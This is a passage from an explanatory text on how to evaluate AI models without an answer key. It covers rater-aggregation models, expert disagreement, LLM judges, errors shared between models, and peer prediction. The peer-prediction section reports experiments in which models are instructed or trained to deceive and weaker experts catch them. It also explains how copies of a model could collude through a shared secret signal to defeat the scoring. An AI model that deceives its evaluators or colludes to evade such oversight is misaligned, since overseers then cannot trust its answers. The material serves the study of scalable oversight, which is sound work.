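No disease: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability of disease is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 per cent, despite the two votes for it. This is partly because the disease is rare, but even if half of all patients had it, the probability would be only 34 per cent, because doctors 1 and 2 raise so many false alarms.

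With yes-or-no answers, the method needs at least three raters unless the evaluator adds assumptions. Three raters can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate seven unknowns: how common the condition is, and each rater's rates of missed cases and false alarms.

Multiplying the doctors' rates together is valid only if their errors are independent both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. One doctor's miss must not make another's more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, calls this assumption dubious because clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same borderline patients.

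Suppose two of three doctors trained at the same hospital, where they learned to mistake old tuberculosis scars for dust disease. Of 100 patients, 40 have dust disease, 20 have only scars and 40 have neither. These two doctors confidently report dust disease in 60 patients. The third doctor trained elsewhere and is right about every patient.

The majority vote puts the number of dust disease cases at 60. Compared with that vote, the colleagues look perfect and the third doctor seems to have missed 20 cases. The method therefore gives the colleagues' votes more weight in the next round, and its answers don't change. It ends by rating the colleagues 100 per cent accurate and the third doctor 80 per cent, but the true figures are the reverse. This wrong solution fits the votes perfectly, so adding more patients of the same kind wouldn't expose it, but biopsies of a few disputed patients would.

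Torrance found the same pattern in computer simulations with three and four raters. When raters shared errors, the method underestimated their error rates and overestimated those of the independent raters. It also usually overestimated how common a disease was if fewer than half of the patients had it.

More raters don't necessarily help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves this with an extreme case, in which a single judge's vote carries no information about the answer, but the judges agree with each other much more often when the answer is yes. A method that assumes independence can do no better than always guessing the more common answer, even with infinitely many judges, whereas one that accounts for the dependence is almost always right.

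When a dispute is about values, the method still produces an answer, even though no answer is correct. If two thirds of doctors care more about length of life and one third care more about side effects, the method will tend to count the minority's views as errors.

### Scoring against a spread of opinion

An evaluator can also leave the disagreement unresolved and score the model against all the experts' opinions. If six of ten specialists prefer drug A and four prefer drug B, a model might earn 0.6 points for choosing A and 0.4 for choosing B. The best possible score on that question is then 0.6.

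If six of ten specialists choose drug A and four choose drug B, an evaluator can reward a model that states probabilities for matching that split. One common rule penalises the model, for each specialist, by the squared difference between the probability it gave drug A and the specialist's choice, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B. The average penalty is 0.24 for a model that puts A at 60 per cent and 0.40 for one that is certain of A.

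The meaning of such a score depends on why the specialists disagree. If four of them misread a table, the rule rewards a model for reproducing their mistake. If the trials were too small, the share of specialists who favour A, 60 per cent, may be far from the probability that A prolongs life. If the dispute is about values, the score measures how well the model predicts this panel's views, and another panel might split differently.

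Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, developed a fuller version for skin diagnosis. Their programs choose among 419 conditions based on three photographs. The dermatologists who provided the labels could each list several possible conditions in order of likelihood. Earlier researchers gave a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third place, then treated the condition with the most points as the only correct answer.

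In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, but haemangioma ranked higher on more lists. If tied conditions each get full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33. A program that included haemangioma in its three suggestions but left out melanoma would therefore get full marks.

Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, all compatible with the dermatologists' lists. They scored each program against the most likely condition in each set and averaged the results. The suggestions that left out melanoma contained the most likely condition in 70 per cent of the sets under one statistical model and 52 per cent under another. A program that suggested both conditions scored 100 and 99 per cent.

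The most likely condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. Scoring against a single label typically overestimated the programs' accuracy, which could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on the set of probabilities used. When Stutz and colleagues also required programs to get the second and third most likely conditions right, the programs' scores fell sharply and their ranking changed.

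These scores depend on how much weight the statistical model gives the dermatologists' opinions, and nobody knows the right weight. Stutz and colleagues therefore report results for a range of weights. They also discussed some of the most uncertain cases with two other dermatologists, who attributed only a little of the disagreement to mistakes and most of it to inconclusive photographs or missing information, which another vote on the same photographs would not supply.

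### How often professionals agree

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests how well models reply in conversations about health. Physicians decide whether each reply meets a criterion, such as asking for missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. They found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had only two graders.

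Agreement on 77.5 per cent of cases is less impressive than it sounds, because about 77 per cent of all verdicts were "met". Two physicians who gave that verdict at random 77 per cent of the time would agree on about 65 per cent of cases. HealthBench reports agreement of 55 to 75 per cent, both between physicians and between physicians and its grading model. This range is probably lower because the measure used gives equal weight to "met" and "not met".

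Borgohain and Mariathas found that few physicians were unusually strict or lenient. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8 per cent. The rest depended on the particular case or on chance.

The clearest source of disagreement was missing information. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations for missing context, ambiguous wording or a question that medicine hasn't settled. Graders disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4 per cent of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2 per cent of cases without any uncertainty. The last two figures may be so close because physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree that a reply should describe the evidence as unsettled.

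The labels explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would leave most of it in place. Some of the rest may arise because the same person judges the same case differently at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same atypical breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so there is no way to tell from the data how often this happened.

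Agreement in other evaluations ranges from moderate to almost perfect, depending on what people have to judge. For *GDPval* (2025), professionals spent over an hour on each comparison of unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three clinicians marked 108 replies about cancer patients. The graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored answers to business cases and disagreed on how many items to mark. Their marking schemes averaged 10.7 items, and two schemes for the same question differed by 3.6 items on average. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had experts rate people's conflict resolution and project management in conversations, after several rounds of practice in rating consistently with one another.

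In two other evaluations, experts answered narrower questions. *MKA* (2026) had experts check whether a model's work met specific factual, numerical and structural requirements. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had two physicians read 95 simulated emergency consultations and judge whether the model had given in to the patient.

| Evaluation | Agreement between people | Agreement between automated grader and people |
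|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 71% | 66% |
| *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* | 69% to 78% | Similar |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | 46.7% of scores within 10 points | 40% of scores within 10 points |
| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Kappa 0.45 to 0.64 | Similar |
| *MKA* | 99.8% | 96.2% |
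| *SycoEval-EM* | Kappa 0.94 | Kappa 0.94 to 0.96 |

The rows use different units, so they can't be ranked. Still, people agreed far more often about a specific fact than about overall quality. An evaluator can therefore raise agreement by asking narrower questions, but may then stop measuring what a customer or patient cares about.

### When a model can beat the experts' agreement

Evaluators often treat agreement between experts as the most that an automated grader can achieve. *MKA* calls it a "ceiling", and *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls it a "realistic reference point". If one professional agrees with another only 71 per cent of the time, it seems unreasonable to expect a grader to do better.

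A grader can do better if it is more accurate than the professionals. Suppose one of the two pieces of work in each comparison really is better, and each professional independently identifies it with probability r. Two professionals agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.71

This gives an r of about 82 per cent, meaning that a professional is right about 82 per cent of the time and a perfect grader would agree with one equally often. A grader that was right 95 per cent of the time would agree with a professional about 79 per cent of the time, provided their errors were independent. A perfect grader would agree with the majority verdict of three professionals about 92 per cent of the time.

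However, a grader can also agree with professionals more than 71 per cent of the time without being more accurate than they are. Suppose neither piece of work is objectively better, but in each comparison 82 per cent of professionals prefer the same one. Two professionals then agree about 71 per cent of the time. A grader that always picks the popular choice agrees with 82 per cent of them, because it has learned the profession's taste and doesn't vary as individuals do. The figures would be the same if the popular choice were objectively better, so they can't show whether the grader is more accurate or only more typical.

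*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a grader that exceeded the supposed ceiling set by agreement among physicians. On 1,296 judgements, the grader scored 0.930 against the majority verdict of three physicians, using a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements. The margins of error overlap slightly, and the physicians were better at detecting critical errors, by 0.930 to 0.906. The result shows that the grader was at least as close to the physicians' consensus as a typical physician was. Checking whether that consensus was right would take other evidence, such as patients' later outcomes.

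This benchmark left out the physician under test, which matters because anyone looks more accurate when compared with a majority that includes their own vote. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses the same safeguard. It started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all considered gradable, but could use only 78 because the published data didn't always show which dermatologist had made which diagnosis. Those 78 cases had more possible diagnoses and lower confidence than the rest, so the comparison covers unusually hard cases.

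### When specialists can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one specialist. If a patient's symptoms could come from the heart, lungs, nerves or blood, a cardiologist may be able to rule out the heart without knowing the actual cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from answers that experts have ruled out.

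For each multiple-choice question, the evaluator picks one of the K options at random and asks a specialist in the relevant field whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator knows the answer. If the specialist says no, the evaluator knows only that this option is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options.

Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of rejections in which the model had chosen the rejected option. A model that answers correctly never chooses a rejected option. When it answers incorrectly, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist rejected that same option is 1 ÷ (K − 1). Therefore

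q = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

If there are four options and the model chose the rejected one 5 per cent of the time, an evaluator can calculate its accuracy as 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85 per cent, without knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.

A rejection contains less information than a full answer, so the evaluator needs more rejections to reach the same precision. With 400 rejections, an accuracy estimate of 85 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 3.5 points for 400 full answers. Matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A times as many rejections, where K is the number of options per question and A is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many in this example, which has four options, but 71 times as many for a model that is right 20 per cent of the time on questions with 16 options.

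Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing benchmarks with small OpenAI models. They used 300 rejections per run, or 120 for the science test GPQA, and averaged three runs. They also combined rejections with a smaller number of full answers, giving more weight to whichever was more precise.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the full answer key | Estimate from rejections | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
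| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medical examinations) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 59.2% | 65.1% |
| MATH | 44.2% | 48.4% | 44.9% |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% | 83.9% |

The estimates from rejections were close on average, but their typical error in a single run was between about 3 and 9 points. The combined estimate was more stable, but it missed on GPQA because the model happened to do unusually well on the small sample of full answers. When the task was to sort 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the typical error from rejections alone was over 16 points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

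No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from the known answers, so every rejection was correct. The results confirm that the formula works, but they don't show how reliably a cardiologist can rule out heart disease.

Even a few wrong rejections can lower the estimated accuracy substantially. Suppose 5 per cent of the rejected options are correct. A perfect model would choose the rejected option 5 per cent of the time, and the formula would give it an accuracy of 85 per cent with four options and 25 per cent with 16. With four options, a model that is right 85 per cent of the time would appear to be right 73 per cent of the time.

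The estimate can also be too high. If specialists choose which option to reject, they may pick an absurd one that no model would choose. Then q is zero and the formula gives an accuracy of 100 per cent, however poor the model is. Picking the option at random prevents this, but it doesn't protect against errors that the specialist and the model share. If the model wrongly gives the heart as the cause and the cardiologist agrees, the evaluator records a correct answer instead of a rejection that would have counted against the model.

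## Models as judges, and agreement between models as evidence

Specialists' time is expensive even when they only have to rule answers out, so many evaluators have a model mark the outputs instead. The model judge's job is harder without an answer key. A judge with a key can mark the claim that the median time from first exposure to diagnosis is 22 years by comparing two numbers, but a judge without one has to work out the median itself or decide whether 22 years sounds plausible.

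### Withholding the answer key

Han and colleagues' November 2026 solar-cell study also tested whether source passages could replace a missing answer key, and how weaker judges compared with the strongest one. Six question-answering systems, all using the small model Qwen3-14B, each answered 755 questions. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4 per cent matched the values computed from 45,441 device records. Three judges marked the answers using the key, up to eight passages from the literature, or only the question and answer.

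| Judge | What it saw | Agreement with the computed truth | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Passages | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 88.4% | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Passages | 67.7% | 30.1% | 40.9% |
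| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 55.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 85.0% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Passages | 70.5% | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 49.2% | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Without the answer key, both Qwen judges scored below the 79.6 per cent that a judge would get by rejecting every answer, even when they had the passages.

The passages hardly helped Claude because many questions asked for a median or a count across many papers, which eight passages can't establish. Even on questions about a single paper, Claude accepted 30 per cent of the wrong answers with the passages and 35 per cent without them. A paper often reports the efficiency of its control cells as well as that of its best cell, so a judge can find a wrong figure in the text and accept it.

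Source material helps a judge more when it contains the answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) was 64.5 per cent with no help, 85.2 per cent with the relevant source knowledge and 91.9 per cent with the correct answer. Claude's balanced accuracy on the solar-cell questions works out at about 79 per cent both with and without the passages.

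A judge can estimate overall accuracy correctly while misjudging many individual answers. Given the passages, Claude put the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8 per cent, almost exactly the true figure. It rejected a third of the correct answers but accepted a similar number of wrong ones, so the errors cancelled out.

Without the answer key, both Qwen judges ranked the worst system first. That system answered without looking anything up and was right 4.2 per cent of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9 per cent of the system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3 per cent, so their estimates of its accuracy must have been at least 65 and 87 per cent respectively. Qwen3-14B had also generated all the answers, so it was judging its own output, and the two Qwen models may share errors.

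Claude did worst at judging the most accurate system, which wrote queries for the database of device records. It accepted 46.6 per cent of that system's wrong answers without the answer key, and 26 per cent when it could see the queries and their results. Seeing a query sometimes let Claude spot a fault, such as a mean calculated instead of a median. Claude might have caught more if it could also have queried the database, but the check would then have come from the records rather than from Claude's judgement.

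In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found that judges in three languages tended to give credit for incorrect answers when they had no reference answer. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85 per cent of the verdicts in some settings, and these changes generally agreed with human verdicts on a subset of the answers. Kranti and Vajjala recommend marking a sample with reference answers before relying on a judge without them.

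*No Free Labels* (2025) helps explain the pattern. Financial professionals and model judges marked the same 1,200 model responses. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the professionals only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. A judge without a reference is in effect marking responses against its own answer, which may be wrong.

When model judges can't tell whether an answer is right, they often approve it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed from run to run. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that checked feedback on faulty Python programs. Most of them approved nearly everything, and a model's rank in general chat comparisons poorly predicted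 how well it caught errors. Raw agreement with an answer key can hide this fault, because when most answers are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with the key on most of them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges, makes this objection to the usual way of validating them.

A model's own beliefs can still affect its judgments when it is given an answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges became unreliable when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. A judge that ignores the key may accept a correct answer that a faulty key would reject, but it can also misgrade answers when the key is correct.

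### What agreement between two models is worth

An evaluator without an answer key can ask a second model the same question and trust the answer if the two models agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows two models that are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions.

| How the errors are related | Both right | Both wrong | Right when they agree |
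|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Identical on half the questions, independent on the rest | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The last column is the share of questions both models get right, divided by the share on which they agree. If the models' errors are independent, the value is 64 ÷ 68. If their errors are identical, the second model's agreement adds no evidence.

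Adding more models can make unanimity less reliable. If ten models, each right 80 per cent of the time, give identical answers on half the questions and independent answers on the rest, a unanimous answer is right only 82 per cent of the time. Ten independent models seldom all agree, so about nine in ten unanimous answers come from the half where the answers are always identical. An evaluator might notice that the models were unanimous on 55 per cent of the questions, when independence predicts 11 per cent. That would reveal the dependence without showing which shared answers were wrong.

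Agreement is stronger evidence on multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no questions, because two models that are both wrong may choose different options. If two models each answered 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, and their errors were random and independent, they would be right 98 per cent of the time when they agreed. If they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong, that figure would fall to 96 per cent. If, in addition, both were wrong on 12 per cent of the questions instead of 4 per cent, with each model's accuracy unchanged, it would fall to 91 per cent.

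### How far current models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

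Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well share more of their errors, since overlap rose with accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, but the majority vote often failed to select the right answer and did worse than the best single model.

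Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Their errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65, using measures that limit the effect of extreme values. In one test, averaging across the models did not reduce their typical bias, whereas independent errors would have made it almost four times smaller. Contrary to Kim and colleagues' result, models from the same family were no more alike than others, so using a second model from another company does not reliably solve the problem.

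Model judges also share errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimates the effective size of a panel of 32 model judges at between about 4.2 and 6.5. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated 55.8 per cent of another judge's errors on HealthBench, compared with the 27.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The middle verdict of the three was never more accurate than the best single judge. The researchers picked that judge using the same data, which favours it, but an evaluator without an answer key couldn't have picked it.

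A very high correlation between models' errors can be misleading when the questions are forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 20 per cent chance would have identical errors whatever happened. If the human figures come from similar questions, the comparison suggests that the models are unusually alike, but the 0.77 reflects the unpredictability of events as well as shared mistakes.

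Overlap in errors also varies greatly between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports how often two models gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions. Among questions that at least one of the two got wrong, the rate was 46.5 per cent for one pair and 2.1 per cent for another. An evaluator can therefore look for a pair with little overlap, but measuring it requires questions with known answers. Two models that rarely share errors about well-documented science might still share them about a village if both learned about it from the same local website.

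A model's confidence doesn't reliably expose errors it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, each tended to choose it again in repeated runs, so checking either model's consistency would not have exposed the error. The sample is too small to reliably estimate how often this happens.

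### When the judge is weaker than the model it marks

A judge might grade yes-or-no questions by answering each one itself and passing any output that matches. If the judge is right 80 per cent of the time, it scores a flawless model at 80 per cent and an exact copy of itself at 100 per cent. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models, with judges overstating the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understating that of stronger ones.

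An evaluator can correct a judge by having people mark a random sample of the same outputs. If the judge's pass rate on the sample is 8 points lower than the people's, the evaluator adds 8 points to the judge's pass rate on all the outputs. This removes the bias. If the judge's verdicts track the truth closely, the evaluator also needs fewer human marks than they would without the judge.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no correction method can cut the number of human marks needed by more than half. For example, suppose the model and the judge each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors. The judge rejects 18 per cent of the model's answers, but half of those are correct. With unlimited judged outputs, the share of human marks saved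 is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. That is 39 per cent here, so an evaluator who would have needed 1,000 human marks still needs about 610.

A judge that was right 99 per cent of the time would reduce the number to about 100. One that shared all the model's errors would pass every output and save nothing. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than their limit allows. The limit matters most for the newest models, since an evaluator may have no better model to use as a judge. Debate is meant to help a weaker judge by giving it opposing arguments, but it is a different procedure and needs to be tested separately.

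### The "surprisingly popular" answer

People's predictions of each other's answers can contain information that their votes lack. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their well-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 per cent say yes and expect 90 per cent to say the same. The other 35 per cent say no, but they know the mistake is tempting and expect 75 per cent to say yes. On average, people predict that about 15 per cent will say no. The actual share is 35 per cent, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it, although most people said yes.

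The same idea could favor the correct diagnosis in the case of the doctor outvoted by two colleagues who mistook tuberculosis scars for dust disease. The colleagues would expect everyone to agree with them. If the third doctor knew they tended to make this mistake, that doctor would predict their verdicts correctly, and the dissenting diagnosis would be more common than the group expected. But the method would also favor a doctor with a mistaken theory who knew that colleagues rejected it. It assumes that people who have the right answer predict the group's answers better than others do. It also requires someone to have the right answer, and among models that all learned the same mistake, there may be none that does.

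### Peer prediction for language models

*Peer prediction* scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other respondents' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models in a paper for the ICLR conference. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. A separate model, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to give the answer it gave.
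3. The expert reads the answer of another participant (the source) and makes the estimate again.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.
5. The procedure repeats this for all pairs of participants and all experts, and averages each participant's scores as a source.

The source earns 0.69 points if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 40 per cent, and loses 0.69 if its answer lowers the estimate to 10 per cent. The expert also earns points for giving accurate probabilities.

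In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small circle rolling around one with three times its radius. Most people say that the small circle turns three times, but it turns four times. People who know this can usually predict that others will say three, but people who say three don't expect others to say four. The question appeared in a 1982 American college entrance exam with the wrong official answer, so a marker using the key would have penalised people who understood the problem.

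Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects, withholding the answer keys from the scoring procedure. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, larger Llama models scored higher on average than smaller ones. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

They also told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked how well the scores separated the two groups. Ordinary model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and its resistance to deception increased as the size gap grew. In another experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it using peer prediction scores from a 0.135-billion-parameter expert, which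 restored most of the lost accuracy.

These results show that a weak model can help catch a stronger one that has been told to lie. They are weaker evidence about cases where the stronger model believes its false claim. The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and the ratio of two models' sizes is only a rough guide to their difference in ability. The scores rank the participants against each other and don't measure the percentage of answers that were correct. A run with two 8-billion-parameter participants took 20 to 80 hours of processor time, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary judge marking one model.

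### When honesty pays

Qiu and colleagues prove that no model can expect to gain by lying when the others are honest, provided that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the participants' answers relate to one another and the experts report their probabilities honestly. A second theorem lets beliefs differ, as long as they come from the same population, they don't differ too widely, and there are many participants and experts.

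The number of participants and experts needed for the guarantee can be very large. With four possible answers, a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, a gain from lying of at most 0.1 points and modest differences in belief (a value of 1 for the combined bound in the theorem), the formula gives about 720 of each. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than a minimum, and the experiments used only a handful of models. But the guarantee does not cover groups that small, so support for the method there comes from the experiments alone.

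Sharing training data weakens the connection between honesty and truth, although the guarantee of honesty still holds. Suppose the answers are yes or no, both equally common, and the expert knows how often the participants agree. Two honest models that are each right 80 per cent of the time earn about 0.07 points per question on average if their errors are independent, and 0.69 if their errors are identical. In a group of nine such models with identical errors and one model that is always right, the perfect model earns the least, 0.19 points, while each of the others earns about 0.64.

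Longer answers could reduce this problem, because an explanation of the right answer may also help the expert guess which mistake others will make. The training experiment used four copies of one model, so the method can detect lying among models that learned from the same data. It cannot detect a mistake that all the copies sincerely make.

Coordination is a more serious threat. If all participants ignored the question and answered according to the same secret coin toss, each answer would predict the others perfectly and earn 0.69 points, about ten times what the honest, independent models earn. The theorems cover only a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a hard problem that needs more research. A large and varied group makes collusion harder, though copies of one model might coordinate without communicating, by reasoning alike.

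A model also has no incentive to report something only it knows. If it had found the village's population in an unpublished letter, that number would not help an expert predict the other models' answers. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a larger and more varied group, so that no model can be sure it alone knows a fact, but they call this remedy a heuristic. The difficulty remains for original research, because a new result is by definition something the other participants don't yet know.

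### Ranking models without labels

Some evaluators only need to know which model is best. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) take three models at a time and have each one evaluate the other two, which should identify the worst of the three. They repeat this with different trios to build a ranking, and report that the ranking reliably matched the true order on summaries, multiple-choice questions and dialogue.

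The method assumes that a good model and a mediocre one can both identify a poor one. This assumption fails if the two weaker models make the same errors. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the other two are right 70 per cent of the time and always give the same answers. If each model judges the others by comparing their answers with its own, the two weaker models will rank each other above the best model, which will come last in the vote.

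Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonerRank*, ask models for an answer, an explanation and supporting evidence, then build a consensus answer from the models that seem most reliable. They report better rankings than those from majority voting or trios. They still assume that the models with the most coherent explanations are usually right, but models can be coherent and share a false belief.

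Methods that infer graders' reliability from their agreement are easier to defend when a few correct answers are known. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combine up to 33 imperfect model graders to choose the best of many answers to a question. They estimate each grader's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others, much as Dawid and Skene did for doctors, and use correct answers for about 1 per cent of the questions to estimate how often answers are right. Their system raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B to 87.7 per cent, similar to that of o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. The calculation assumes that the graders' errors are independent once the truth is known, so the gain shows only that this assumption was close enough on the benchmarks tested.

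Evaluators can also check a scoring tool against a difference they have created themselves. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare the safety of models in Norwegian but had no labelled test, so they made copies of models with the tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. Their tool separated the originals from the altered copies well. Scores depended more on the model being tested than on the judge or the model asking the questions, and they became stable after about ten runs.

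These checks show that the tool responds to a large, known difference in safety, but not that it can rank two ordinary models correctly or that a high score means safe use in a Norwegian public office, as Gautam and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator of factual claims could similarly plant errors in a report and check that the score falls, though planted errors may be easier to notice than the model's own.

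### Testing whether a judge knows the answers

In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, de Wynter (2026) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, which tests a judge without labelled examples. It covers questions with two possible labels and requires a rubric, a list of criteria that together determine the label. For instance, a judge might decide whether a letter is a complaint, using criteria such as whether the writer describes a fault and asks for a remedy.

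The judge labels the letter and produces a similar one that should get the same label. A verifier, which may be a simple program, then picks one of two checks at random. It tests either whether both letters give the same results on the rubric, or whether each part of the original that bears on a criterion has a counterpart in the new letter. The judge can't change the new letter after the verifier picks a check. A judge that doesn't understand the labels might produce a letter that passes one check, but shouldn't be able to produce one that passes both.

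De Wynter gives the chance that an ignorant judge passes r rounds as (1/4)ʳ, or 1.6 per cent for three rounds. If the judge fails, the algorithm reverses its label with a probability the evaluator sets in advance. The share of cases in which the judge passes indicates how much to trust the judge.

In one experiment the judges labelled strings of zeros and ones. A decision tree, a simple program that had learned the rules from examples, passed the test on 100 per cent of strings that followed those rules and 5 per cent of strings that followed different ones. OpenAI's o3-mini passed on 81 and 28 per cent respectively. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar rules is clear, but 28 per cent is far above the formula's 1.6 per cent, so passing on a single string is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

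The guarantee also depends on the rubric. If the evaluator's rubric leads to the wrong label, a judge can pass every round by following it, and de Wynter notes that the guarantee then applies to the substitute rubric and not to the unknown truth. The verifier must also be able to apply the criteria correctly. That is feasible for letters of complaint, but no list of criteria would let a verifier work out how many people lived in the village in 1911.

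## Testing whether a model's answers are consistent

An evaluator can look for contradictions between a model's answers to related questions even when no record survives, as with a village's population in 1911. This doesn't require an answer key, a specialist or a second model.

### What a contradiction proves

Fluri and colleagues put the idea in a general form. Suppose that whenever some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, logic guarantees that their true answers stand in a relation Q. A model f is consistent with this rule if

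P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

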